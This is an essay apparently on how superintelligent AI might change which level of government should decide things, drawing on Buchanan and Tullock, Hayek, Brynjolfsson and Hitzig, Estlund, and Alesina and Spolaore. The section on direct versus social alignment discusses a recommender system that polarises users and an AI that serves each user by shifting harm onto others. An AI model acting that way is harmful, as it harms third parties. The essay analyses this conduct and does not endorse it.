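Even a sizeable harm to outsiders may not justify moving a decision to a larger group, because deciding together takes time and effort. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock consider a person choosing a constitution before she knows which side of later disputes she will be on. She expects to bear external costs, which other people's actions impose on her, and decision-making costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement with them. For each activity, she compares the total of these costs under three arrangements: everyone acts alone, the people concerned bargain voluntarily, or the group decides and can compel its members. She should prefer the arrangement with the lowest total.

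People put up with many side effects of others' choices because a collective decision could also go against them. The colour of a colleague's car affects everyone who has to look at it, but a rule about car colours would also apply to their own cars.

AI could change who should decide, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the households of a town heat with wood, and a typical resident expects to lose 10 units of well-being to other people's smoke. Under a town-wide rule, she would lose 12 units to meetings and haggling and another 2 to the remaining smoke and the risk of a rule that suits her badly. The total of 14 is worse than the smoke, so the decision stays private. If AI cuts the loss from meetings and haggling from 12 to 1, the total falls to 3 and she should want the town to decide. If AI also lets neighbours negotiate directly, and she loses only 0.5 to negotiating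 and 1 to the remaining smoke, she does better than under the town's rule and the decision becomes private again.

| Situation | Each household decides alone | Neighbours bargain | The town decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | Too costly to attempt | 12 + 2 = 14 |
| AI makes town decisions cheap | 10 | Too costly to attempt | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| AI makes bargains cheap too | 10 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

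The smoke starts out equally harmful in all three situations, but the best place for the decision changes twice. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that external effects are neither sufficient nor necessary for collective choice. The remedy may be worse than the harm, and people who had removed every external effect by private contract, for example by hiring their own police force, might still prefer a public force because it is cheaper to run.

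The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* argues that requiring more people to agree protects each member better against bad decisions but makes agreement harder to reach. Under unanimity, no collective decision can harm members without their consent, but each voter can hold out for the whole benefit of the deal. If AI made agreement easy, the best voting rule should move towards unanimity, and a collective decision that needs everyone's consent is close to a voluntary contract. The case for letting a majority overrule the rest on matters like smoke is therefore strongest when AI has made voting easy but unanimous agreement is still hard to reach.

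### Whether AI would make bargaining cheap

The last row of the table relies on an idea usually credited to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people can deal with side effects by private agreement if rights are well defined and bargaining costs are low enough. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tests how AI agents bargain when they can write their own contracts, cites economists' speculation that such agents could drastically cut the cost of making deals and so bring about a "Coasean Singularity". A thousand households, each represented by its own agent, could then settle their disputes over smoke overnight.

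Some of the obstacles are mistakes that better systems should avoid. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) imagines a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that walks away after two. The agents never reach a deal that both the buyer and the seller would have liked.

Strategic behaviour is harder to remove. According to *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book, bargaining takes a lot of time and effort because each side hides what it would accept, hoping to get more of the gains. Superintelligent help might make everyone better at hiding it. A single system serving all the households would know their true limits and could propose a fair split at once, but only if the households had agreed to let it use what each had told it in confidence.

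Bargaining sometimes fails even when it costs nothing. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce the spending on which other firms depend. Each firm gains by automating, whatever the others do, and rivals can't observe or verify how much it has automated, so a promise to hold back is worth little. The paper concludes that the remedy must change each firm's incentives directly and can't rely on voluntary agreement. A superintelligence might solve the verification problem, but a firm could still refuse to sign and profit from the restraint of those that did. The table's low figure for bargaining therefore shouldn't be assumed where many parties can benefit from a deal without joining it.

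Bargaining also requires an initial assignment of rights. Buchanan and Tullock expected costless bargaining to remove external effects however rights were first assigned, but the assignment determines who pays. If residents have a right to clean air, stove owners must buy permission to light their stoves; otherwise, residents must pay them to stop. If the rest of humanity held rights over a person's lunch, she would have to buy those rights before eating. Buchanan and Tullock deliberately skip the initial definition of rights, so their comparison can't determine what those rights should be.

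Bargaining also cannot protect people who are unable to take part in it. The descendants of an edited embryo cannot bargain with its parents, and no payment can undo an irreversible launch of self-replicating probes. These effects remain reasons to move a decision to a higher level, even if prices and negotiation are enough in the cases of smoke, wheat and sandwiches.

### AI that serves its user at others' expense

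A superintelligence that deferred to people would face the same problem every time someone gave it an instruction. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on others, from social alignment, in which it takes account of the welfare of everyone it affects. In one example, a developer named Mark has a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network but also polarises their politics. If the result dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment. If he knows about it and carries on, the system is doing what he wants at society's expense.

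Perfect direct alignment would make such conflicts worse, because a superintelligence that did exactly what each user asked would be very good at shifting harm onto other people. Perfect social alignment, read literally, would build the all-affected principle into the AI. Korinek and Balwit avoid this by asking for a balance that society would choose, rather than the removal of every external effect. They even count harms that work through prices, such as lower wages when AI replaces workers. Filburn's wheat affected other farmers in the same way. But they accept that a company's AI may take customers from a rival, since society's norms permit lawful competition that benefits consumers.

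What the norms permit depends on which group holds them. Korinek and Balwit describe social alignment within a group, a country or the whole world, and expect larger groups to agree on less. They think nearly everyone would agree that AI should not cause human extinction, or displace all human labour without ensuring that people have enough to live on. A company's AI system can therefore serve everyone with a stake in the company but harm the country, or serve the country but harm the world.

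One proposal is to place some norms directly on AI systems as well as on the people who operate them. For a system that defers to people, those norms would have to include the filters that determine which effects of a choice count, because a system that chose the filters itself would be deciding how far each person's freedom extends. For example, a system asked to help parents edit an embryo could report every effect it foresaw on later generations, but it would need a rule made by people to determine which of those effects gave anyone else a say.

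## Whether local knowledge still favours local decision

Effects on outsiders are a reason to move a decision to a higher level, but people on the spot know things a distant authority doesn't, which is a common reason to leave the decision with them. A village teacher knows which pupils walk an hour to school and which families speak another language at home, and a minister in the capital does not. If a superintelligence knew this and could tell the minister, subsidiarity would lose one of its main practical arguments.

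### What Hayek argued

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave this argument its classic form in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Writing against economists who believed that a central board could plan an economy, he first conceded that the board's problem would be one of pure logic if it had all the relevant information and knew everyone's preferences and every available means. It would only have to move resources around until no further swap could help. For example, if a radio maker would give up a tonne of tin for two tonnes of copper, and a canner would give three tonnes of copper for a tonne of tin, the board should move some tin to the canner and some copper to the radio maker.

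Hayek objected that nobody ever has this information. It exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people, who alone know how much their ends matter to them. He granted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge concerns what he called the particular circumstances of time and place, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock or a steamer about to sail half empty. A central board that works from statistics loses this knowledge, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly, for example when one supplier fails to deliver and another has to step in at once.

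He concluded that people who know the circumstances should make the decisions. They also need some information about conditions elsewhere, which prices supply in compressed form. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of firms use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine.

Hayek's argument supports local authority less firmly than people often assume. He wrote that others can use a person's special knowledge only if they leave the decision to him or make it with his "active coöperation". A ministry that consulted a village teacher and took her answers seriously would meet the second condition and still make the decision itself.

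Prices also don't help in choosing a history syllabus. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, finds a similar problem inside software companies. One engineer knows that a system keeps deleted data for 72 hours, someone else knows which users this could hurt, and no price brings the two facts together. Hayek's point that knowledge is dispersed therefore applies to many collective decisions that prices can't coordinate.

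Writers who invoke Hayek often add two claims that his 1945 essay does not make. One is that much local knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed this idea. The other is that some knowledge doesn't exist until people choose and act, which Hayek argued elsewhere. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* relies on both claims to argue that even a very capable AI could not replace markets.

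### Computing power and knowledge

The socialist economist Oskar Lange thought that computers had answered Hayek. According to the Cosmos Institute, he called the market an old-fashioned calculating device and expected an electronic computer to solve the same equations in under a second. He may have been right about the equations. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) reports a program that calculated the production needed across 2,600 linked industries in less than a hundredth of a second, and concludes that arithmetic is not the main obstacle to planning, at least for fixed systems of that size.

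Hayek worried mainly about getting the right numbers into the equations. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where information is held from where someone does the calculation. In a sealed-bid auction for a painting, the bidders know what it is worth to them, and the auctioneer works out who has won. A faster auctioneer would announce the winner sooner but still wouldn't know what the painting was worth to someone who hadn't bid.

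Machines may be able to acquire tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot state. Such knowledge once seemed certain to stay with the people who had it, and Polanyi thought that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. Cars now drive themselves, because machines can learn from recordings of what drivers do even if the drivers can't explain it.

The Cosmos Institute replies that driving is an unusually simple case. It gives the example of a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. She draws on years of dealing with local people, her own reputation is at risk, and her questions change how the borrower behaves. Anyone training a machine on such meetings would first have to decide what to record, and might leave out details such as the handshake. These are good reasons to doubt a system trained on transcripts,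 but weaker reasons to doubt a superintelligence, which could spend years talking to borrowers and learn for itself which signs matter. The stronger obstacle may be that borrowers don't want a machine to take part in these meetings.

### A model of headquarters and local managers

In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig treat computing power and the movement of knowledge as separate forces in a model of the firm. Their example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. All three can put effort into things that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They work harder if they expect to keep more of the proceeds, and their shares depend on who owns the cafés.

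The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties might join the business. A manager who makes extra effort therefore gets one third of what the effort adds when everyone works together, one sixth of what it would add if she worked with only headquarters, and half of what it would add if she worked by herself.

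Call the value of her extra effort *v* when she works with headquarters and one café. Two numbers then determine who should own the cafés:

- The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable her effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. A λ of 1 means no gain.
- Local autonomy, α, is the share of *v* that she could produce alone with her own café. It runs from 0 to 1.

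If headquarters owns both cafés, the second part of her reward is λ*v*/6 and the third is zero, since she has no café to run alone. If she owns her café, the second part is *v*/6 and the third is α*v*/2. The first part is the same either way. Central ownership therefore motivates her more if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Owning the cafés never weakens headquarters' incentives, so central ownership produces more in total when this condition holds (Proposition 1). If α is 0.2, coordination must make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable to meet the condition.

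Proposition 2 covers Hayek's case, in which a manager's knowledge cannot be transferred. A café is useless to headquarters without its manager's knowledge, so when headquarters works with only one manager, owning the other café adds nothing. Central ownership then does not improve coordination but still removes the manager's fallback, so the managers should own the cafés. But if AI can extract what they know, headquarters can acquire that knowledge along with the physical assets, and Proposition 1 applies again.

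Proposition 3 adds limited computing power. Suppose there are N managers and headquarters can process information about only K cafés at a time. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 6.2 if headquarters can handle two cafés and about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. Better computers could therefore turn a weak case for central control into a strong one, even if the cafés gain no more from coordination than before. The table also gives the thresholds for managers who could do everything alone.

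| Cafés headquarters can handle (K) | Threshold for λ if α = 0.2 | Threshold for λ if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 11.11 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 4.44 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 2.22 |

Propositions 1 and 3 give sufficient conditions, so central ownership may still be better below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'. A λ of 1.1 would therefore not prove that the managers should own the cafés.

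Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support the model with examples from retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields sent each shop instructions from a central computer system on when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder boasted that the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. Across American retailing, firms with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Lower prices, mergers and cheap imports could explain part of that shift, and the economists accept that past trends may not predict the effects of much stronger AI.

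The model is about firms, and a manager's independence matters in it only because she works harder when she has it. It can still help clarify an argument about who should run a village school. Someone who wants the ministry to take over should be able to say how much more the teachers' work would achieve if one authority directed every school. The gain might be large for tracking a measles outbreak but close to nothing for teaching local history, however much the ministry knew about the village.

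### Knowledge can also flow outwards

Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that head office has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, head office understands marketing and supply chains, while a manual already tells the local manager how to do much of her job. If AI makes knowledge easy to move, the manager could acquire what head office knows and leave the chain. A restaurant owner with a good enough AI system could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large company.

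In the model, this would raise α. If a manager's autonomy rose from 0.2 to 1 while headquarters learned to handle all ten cafés, the threshold would fall from 6.22 only to 2.22, not to 1.24, so a coordination gain of 1.5 would no longer guarantee that central ownership was better. The gain might also shrink, because the managers' own AI systems could coordinate with one another. Goldfarb gives the example of online marketplaces, where a platform handles payments and logistics while thousands of sellers make their own business decisions.

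Brynjolfsson and Hitzig anticipate part of this reply. They agree that knowledge can move outwards from the centre, but still expect centralisation to prevail where activities depend heavily on each other. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how common such activities are, which neither measures, and partly about who will have access to powerful AI. Goldfarb sees no reason in their paper why it should stay at headquarters, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024. If a superintelligence served every level of government equally, neither local nor central government could claim to be better informed.

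Goldfarb doesn't assume that spreading ability is good, since the same tools could help more people mount cyberattacks or build advanced weapons. He also doubts that a model of firms can support large conclusions about Hayek and socialism. If it could, he adds, his own argument would support equally large conclusions in favour of decentralisation.

### A simulated planner beats a simulated market

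Directly comparing central and local decisions would be more informative than a model whose numbers have not been measured. Fernández Salguero describes such a comparison from June 2026, run in simulated economies with 150 industries and 140 firms. A central planner receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of demand, calculates what each industry must produce and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. An improved market has steadier prices and better protection against shortages. The program scores each arrangement on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and pollution.

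The planner's average loss on the five economies held back for testing was 0.11, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the improved one. It also did best in all ten training economies and in a hundred more that Fernández Salguero generated later.

He nevertheless warns against treating this as evidence that planning works better. The program assigns firms to industries at random and lets no new firms enter, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 industries have no firm at all. The planner knows which industries supply which others, while the firms neither use this information nor buy inputs from each other. The program also always records zero violations of people's rights by the planner, so the planner can't lose points for them. Four of the five types of test economy had already appeared in training. Running the program more times can't remove these advantages because they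 are built into every run.

His most relevant criticism is that the program gives the planner an average of each region's hidden local information, which is just the kind of knowledge Hayek thought a planner would struggle to collect. The result shows that a planner who already has most of the facts can beat a market with two fifths of its industries missing, but it provides little evidence on whether a planner could get those facts.

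### Preferences that form in the choosing

Even if a superintelligence could get the facts, including everything now in anyone's head, it might not be able to work out what free exchange would produce. Buchanan argued in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982) that even an all-knowing designer could not do this, unless people lack free will. His reason was that people form their preferences as they choose, rather than bringing a complete list to the market, so they do not know beforehand what they will choose.

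Sony's surveys found no demand for a cassette player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. The Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what people said they wanted would have revealed this preference, which the product helped create.

Buchanan's conclusion is too strong. Tomorrow's storm doesn't exist yet either, but forecasters can often predict it. Sony's surveys failed to predict what people would want after trying a Walkman, but a better forecaster might have succeeded. A correctly predicted choice can also still be free, as when a husband knows his wife will order the fish.

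Suppose a village has never discussed its history syllabus, and a superintelligence simulates the discussion and predicts that the villagers would choose to teach about a local strike. If the outcome depends on who speaks first, or on whether the oldest residents attend, each way of holding the meeting could have a different correct prediction. Whoever chooses among these predictions has much of the power that the meeting would have had. The easiest way to avoid giving anyone this power is to hold the meeting. The villagers may also come to care about the strike only by arguing over it, in which case a syllabus based on the prediction would be introduced before they wanted it.

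### People with reasons to mislead

Perfect knowledge is also hard to get from people who gain by hiding what they know. If a ministry gives more tutors to the schools with the greatest needs, every school has a reason to exaggerate. Fernández Salguero reports a simulation in which 1,500 claimants overstate their needs by between 15% and 140%. Penalising large gaps between a claim and an independent estimate catches 91% of the exaggerations and leaves the exaggerators worse off on average. But the penalty is severe by design, and it works only because the auditor already has a fairly good estimate of the truth.

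Economists have devised rules that reward honesty without such an estimate. One, the pivotal mechanism, charges people for the loss their reports impose on others. Suppose three villages must choose a hospital site. Village A would gain 30 units more from the northern site, while B and C would each gain 10 more from the southern one. If all three report truthfully, the northern site wins by 30 to 20. B could change the result by claiming 25, but A and C would then lose a net 20 units. The mechanism would charge B those 20 units for a change worth only 10 to it, so B does better to tell the truth.

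The rule fails if villages collude. If B and C both claim 40, south wins by 80 to 30. South would still have won by 40 to 30 with only one of those claims, so neither village was decisive and neither pays anything. The rule also measures gains in money, which favours a rich village over a poor one that needs the hospital more.

A superintelligence might not need to ask people what they need, because it could infer this from their medical records, purchases and private conversations. But it would then have to watch them closely, with their permission. Deciding locally reduces the incentive to misstate needs without such close monitoring. A village that pays for tutors from its own fixed budget has no reason to overstate how many it needs, although it may still exaggerate when the region sets the size of that budget.

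### Surprises and delays

Hayek believed that when circumstances change often, the people nearest to them are better placed to decide. Powerful AI systems might make change more frequent. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) describes systems that create subordinate agents, open new markets and change what is bought and sold, so an arrangement that works now may fail later. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly expect machines to create more contingencies for other machines to consider. If so, each improvement in forecasting could also add to what must be forecast.

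The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI will remain unable to predict some things. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), he doubts that AI will soon predict a coin toss, which depends on too many variables, and doubts even more that it will predict systems whose parts influence each other. A society full of AI systems trying to anticipate one another would be an extreme example of such a system.

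Surprises don't automatically favour local decisions. If sensors alert the ministry and the village to a flooded road at the same time, the village doesn't learn of it first. Uncertainty gives a different reason to decide locally. If each village chooses its own syllabus, a bad choice harms that village's children rather than every child in the world. That reason applies only where mistakes stay local. A single mistaken launch of self-replicating probes could affect everyone, so letting many groups decide separately would not help.

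Distance causes delays that no intelligence can remove. Light could travel halfway around the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, a delay that matters for trading shares or avoiding a collision but not for running a school. A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 21 minutes to reach Mars, so a reply can take more than 40 minutes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that landers and rovers there have to act on their own. A settlement around even the nearest star would wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth.

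Such delays require some decisions to be made on the spot, but they leave open who should set the aims. Engineers on Earth choose what a rover should look for, while the rover steers itself around rocks. Distant settlers would need wide discretion in emergencies, but people on Earth could still claim the right to write the settlers' constitution in advance, and communication delays don't determine whether they should have that right.

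### Knowing best and having the right to decide

Even if none of these difficulties mattered, and a ministry advised by a superintelligence did know best what the village's children should learn, the political philosopher David Estlund's argument in *Democratic Authority* (2007) implies that this would not give it the right to decide. Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from superior knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

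The philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians breaks the case for rule by experts into three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some people are better at finding them, and those people should therefore have authority over everyone else. Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third. He compares politics with medicine, where patients sensibly defer to doctors, but a surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government in this way, so its authority needs another basis, which expertise alone can't supply. Even if the pope knew God's will directly, Estlund argues, that would not justify coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

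He thinks a claim to expertise can justify authority even if some people reject it, as long as it is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Crazy and vicious views don't count as reasonable, but many mistaken ones do. In a debate on Cato Unbound (2006), he doubted that any group's claim to know better would pass this test. Educated voters might share a bias that researchers haven't thought to look for, and a reasonable citizen could refuse to be ruled by them for that reason.

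Estlund's opponent, the economist Bryan Caplan, pointed out that majorities boss people around too. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" sounds like a better reason to rule than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test nearly assumes democracy in order to defend it.

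Estlund's book partly answers this. He argues that a jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because a trial is an acceptable procedure that does better than chance. He defends democratic laws in the same way, so his argument requires voters to do better than a coin toss but not better than experts. A procedure other than voting could in principle pass his test, so the argument isn't strictly circular. But the outcome of the test depends heavily on whose objections count as reasonable, and Estlund doesn't fully specify this.

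A superintelligence might pass the test more easily than human experts do. Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to rule by the knowledgeable don't apply to an AI. For example, a long public record of correct forecasts might convince nearly everyone that it was reliable about facts. Such a record would be harder to build on whose history a school should teach, because people who disagree about the answer also disagree about which past answers were right. Donahue's own objection is that people ruled by an AI would lose the chance to achieve something morally worthwhile together.

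In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) sees a further problem with relying on a track record. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can then accept directives without understanding the reasoning behind them, but they must be able to judge the results. Rost doubts they could judge the results if the authority's abilities far exceeded their own.

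Even if a superintelligence defers to people, officials who quote its advice might claim on its behalf that it should rule. When a minister says that the system agrees with her, this may show that she is right, but it doesn't give her the authority to decide.

Likewise, knowing the local children best does not by itself give parents in a village authority over what their neighbours' children learn. Any right the village has to run its school must rest on something else, such as its claim to self-government.

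## How large a political unit should be

Self-government alone doesn't justify letting a village run its school, because the street, the county or the country could also be the group that governs itself. Economists have studied a similar question about how large a state should be. A larger state shares the cost of government among more taxpayers, but it also contains more people who dislike what the government does.

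Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, traces both the main advantage and the main disadvantage of larger countries to the fact that people share public goods. One person's use of a legal system or an army doesn't reduce what is left for others, so each taxpayer can pay less when there are more of them. But everyone in the country also has to live with the same laws and foreign policy, even if they want different ones. With a private good such as a sandwich, people who like turkey and people who like chicken can each eat their own.

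### A world on a line

Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore turned this tradeoff into a formula in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). They imagine the world's population spread evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position represents both where they live and what they want from government, so neighbours want similar things. Each state has one government, which costs *k* however many people it serves. A person at distance *l* from their government gets a benefit of *g*(1 − *al*) from it, where *g* is the benefit at no distance and *a* is the share lost per unit of distance. Everyone in a state pays the same tax.

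Suppose there are N states of equal size, each with its government in the middle. Each state is 1/N wide, so the average person lives 1/(4N) from their government. The world then loses *ga*/(4N) to distance and pays *k*N for its governments. Adding states reduces the loss from distance but raises the bill. The total is lowest when one more small increase in N would save exactly as much as it cost, which happens when *ga*/(4N²) = *k*. The efficient number of states is therefore

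N = √(*ga*/4*k*).

If *ga* is 1 and *k* is 0.01, the best number of states is five, which lose 0.05 to distance and cost another 0.05 to run. The total of 0.10 is only slightly lower than with four states (0.1025) or six (0.1017).

Voters would choose more states in the democratic version of the model, where people at a border can choose which state to join and the number of states changes by one if a majority in every existing state agrees. The stable number, as restated in *Coalitional Stability and Economic Efficiency* (Dahm, 2002), is the largest whole number below √(*ga*/2*k*), which is seven in this example. The same formula gives the number that people at the borders would like best. With *N* states, they live 1/(2*N*) from their government, twice the average distance, but get no discount on their taxes.

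### Leaving a union that pays

A simpler example of Spolaore's, with three equal regions in a row, shows why voters can split a state that is worth keeping. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that union saves each person 6 in taxes. A majority prefers the central region's kind of government to either alternative, but for each person in the north and south, living under it is as bad as losing 8. Northerners and southerners therefore vote to leave, and each gains 2. Each person in the centre loses 6, so the three regions together are worse off.

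The centre could prevent this by paying each northerner and southerner 2.5 to stay, which would leave everyone better off than after a split. Alesina and Spolaore's 1995 version of *On the Number and Size of Nations* predicts too many countries only without a suitable scheme of redistribution. But *The Economic Approach to Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2022) finds that such payments have been rare. It is hard to measure how much people dislike a government, and once a region has agreed to stay, the centre can stop paying. The scheme might also require poor regions to compensate rich ones.

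A superintelligence might help with the measuring, although regions would have a reason to exaggerate. Treaties can help with broken promises. In 1971 Italy agreed with Austria that its German-speaking province of Bolzano would have more autonomy, and that disputes would go to the International Court of Justice. Neither solution settles whether the poor should ever pay the rich to stay.

The prediction that voters create too many states also fails under some assumptions. *The number and size of nations revisited* (Radax, 2009) recalculated the model for populations spread unevenly along the line and found that the prediction held only when the spread was nearly even. In one case, with most people crowded towards one end, the efficient number was three but voters would choose two, because people just outside the crowded state wanted to share its low taxes. *Globalization and Political Geography*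 (Etro, 2003) let voters choose how much to spend and mostly confirmed the original result, though it could reverse. The number of states also depends on the voting rule. If changing the number takes a two-thirds majority, Dahm's results imply that any number from three to seven could persist in the example above, including the efficient five.

The model can't show whether today's 193 members of the United Nations are too many. It is more useful for working out what would happen if the costs changed.

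### Cheaper government and better-fitting services

A superintelligence would probably reduce *k*, the fixed cost of running a state. It could draft a legal code or run a tax office for a small country as well as for a large one. If *k* fell a hundredfold and nothing else changed, the efficient number of states would rise from five to 50, and voters would choose 70. The efficient number would rise only tenfold because it is inversely proportional to the square root of *k*.

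But the same system could also reduce *a*, the loss from living under a government designed for somebody else. A tax office could write to each person in their own language, and a hospital could follow each patient's religious rules. If *a* fell a hundredfold as well, the efficient number would return to five.

| Situation | *ga* | *k* | Efficient number | Number chosen by vote | Total loss at the efficient number | Total loss with one world state |
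|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Government becomes cheap | 1 | 0.0001 | 50 | 70 | 0.01 | 0.2501 |
| Services also fit better | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5 | 7 | 0.001 | 0.0026 |

The same five states are best in the first and last rows, but departing from them matters much less in the last. At the starting point, merging all five into a world state would add 0.16 to the cost. After both improvements, it would add 0.0016. The size of states would then depend mostly on things the model leaves out, such as effects on outsiders and how much say each citizen has.

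How far *a* can fall depends on the decision. A country can't be at war for the citizens who want war and at peace for the others. On matters like that, only *k* falls, and the model implies more and smaller states. But *k* can fall only so far, because people still have to do the choosing. A village of 300 can fill a council of seven without much trouble, but a hamlet of ten would need most of its residents.

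Making people more alike would also reduce *a*. Spolaore observes that governments under pressure to satisfy their citizens have an interest in reducing differences among them, through repression or through education and propaganda. A superintelligent tutor could reduce these differences very efficiently, and the model would include only the benefit. Anyone using the model to argue for a national school system would therefore have to show that the schools were not producing the agreement used to justify them.

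### Oates and the uniform centre

The economist Wallace Oates studied the same tradeoff between levels of government within a country. According to his decentralisation theorem (1972), letting each place choose how much of a service to provide is at least as good as having the central government provide the same amount everywhere, as long as the service doesn't affect outsiders and a larger government can't provide it for less. If one town wants two parks and another wants six, a national standard of four gives the first too many and the second too few.

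The theorem compares local choice with a central government that treats every place alike. With a superintelligence's help, the central government could find out what each town wanted and build two parks in one and six in the other. It could also consider visitors from neighbouring towns, whom a town council has little reason to take into account. If central officials wanted only to serve everyone well, they would never do worse than the towns.

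Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, objected to the assumption that central governments provide the same goods everywhere, long before AI made it look dated. Central governments already build different roads and airports in different places, so Besley and Coate argue that the case for local control has to come from politics. When a national legislature pays for parks out of a shared budget, each district gets its own parks partly at other people's expense. Representatives of a bare majority of districts can vote parks for themselves and make the rest of the country help pay. If the representatives agree to look after every district, voters have a reason to elect someone who values parks more than they do.

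A superintelligence that deferred to the legislature would not fix this, because it would build the parks that the winning coalition had voted for. Local control therefore still has an advantage even after Oates's assumption fails, because a town that pays for its own parks can't pass the cost to anyone else.

### Moving house or changing membership

People can also sort themselves into groups that agree. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that if many towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, each household can move to the town it likes best. People in the same town then want similar things, and towns have to compete for residents.

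Oates's argument depends on some sorting of this kind. *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025) lists two conditions for gains from decentralisation: people must want different things from government, and those who want the same things must live near each other. If people who want two parks and people who want six are evenly mixed in both towns, each town has the same disagreement as the country, and letting towns decide achieves little.

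If government cost less to run, there could be more towns to choose from, which would make it easier for people to sort themselves into towns that suit them. People who no longer needed to live near a job could also move more freely. But households that moved would still leave friends behind, and desirable locations, such as the shore of a particular lake, would still have room for only so many houses.

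Perhaps people could change governments without moving. *Equilibrium National Border and Its Stability* (Berg and Kim, 2016) presents a model in which each person declares a nationality, and their position on a line represents what they want rather than where they live. Two neighbours in a block of flats could then belong to different countries. This could work for health insurance, marriage law and much of schooling, and a superintelligence could easily keep track of whose rules applied to whom. It would not work for wood smoke, because people who share a street breathe the same air whichever authority they have joined, so the authority over smoke has to cover the whole street. Floods, noise and most policing also need an authority that covers everyone in the affected area.

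Membership without territory creates two further problems. Rich people could join a country with low taxes without moving, which would make it hard for any country to support its poor. Membership might also be unstable. In Berg and Kim's model, larger countries offer better public services because they collect more tax. Most people stay where they are if they want very different things, but if they want similar things, each person who switches makes the larger country more attractive to the next, so a few departures can lead to many more. A superintelligence that made every government fit its citizens well could therefore cause most people to join the same one, unless it also removed the advantages of size.

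### Defence and trade

Defence has long been one of the advantages of large states. A large state can spread the cost of an army over more taxpayers, and a foreign threat gives its regions a reason to stay together. When threats recede, states tend to split. Alesina and Spolaore argue in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* that peace may then save less money than people expect, because small countries can pay more per person for defence and may have more local conflicts.

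The effect of superintelligence on defence depends on what the system will do and for whom. If it designs weapons for any state that asks, states with more energy and computing power can build more of them, and size matters more than before. If it refuses to help anyone attack, small states become safer, but only if the refusal applies to everyone. Someone has to decide that for the whole world, so the independence of the smallest units would depend on a global rule.

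Access to markets is another reason for a political unit to be large, but free trade weakens it. When trade barriers are high, a country's borders set the size of its market. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, argue that under free trade even small cultural or linguistic groups can gain from having their own state, since they can still trade with everyone else. In a later paper, they observed that only one of the five most populous countries, the United States, was rich.

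History only partly supports this argument. *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016) reports that the number of countries fell from 125 to 54 between 1830 and 1914, during the first wave of globalisation. A state can overcome a trade barrier by negotiating with the country that imposes it or by conquering that country, so trade favours small states only if their neighbours reliably choose to negotiate.

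A superintelligence could make markets less important by helping small communities produce more of what they need, but it could not give every community its own lithium deposits or chip factory. A small state would especially need secure access to computing power, because its size would be practical only while that computing power kept the cost of government low.

### Size and a citizen's influence

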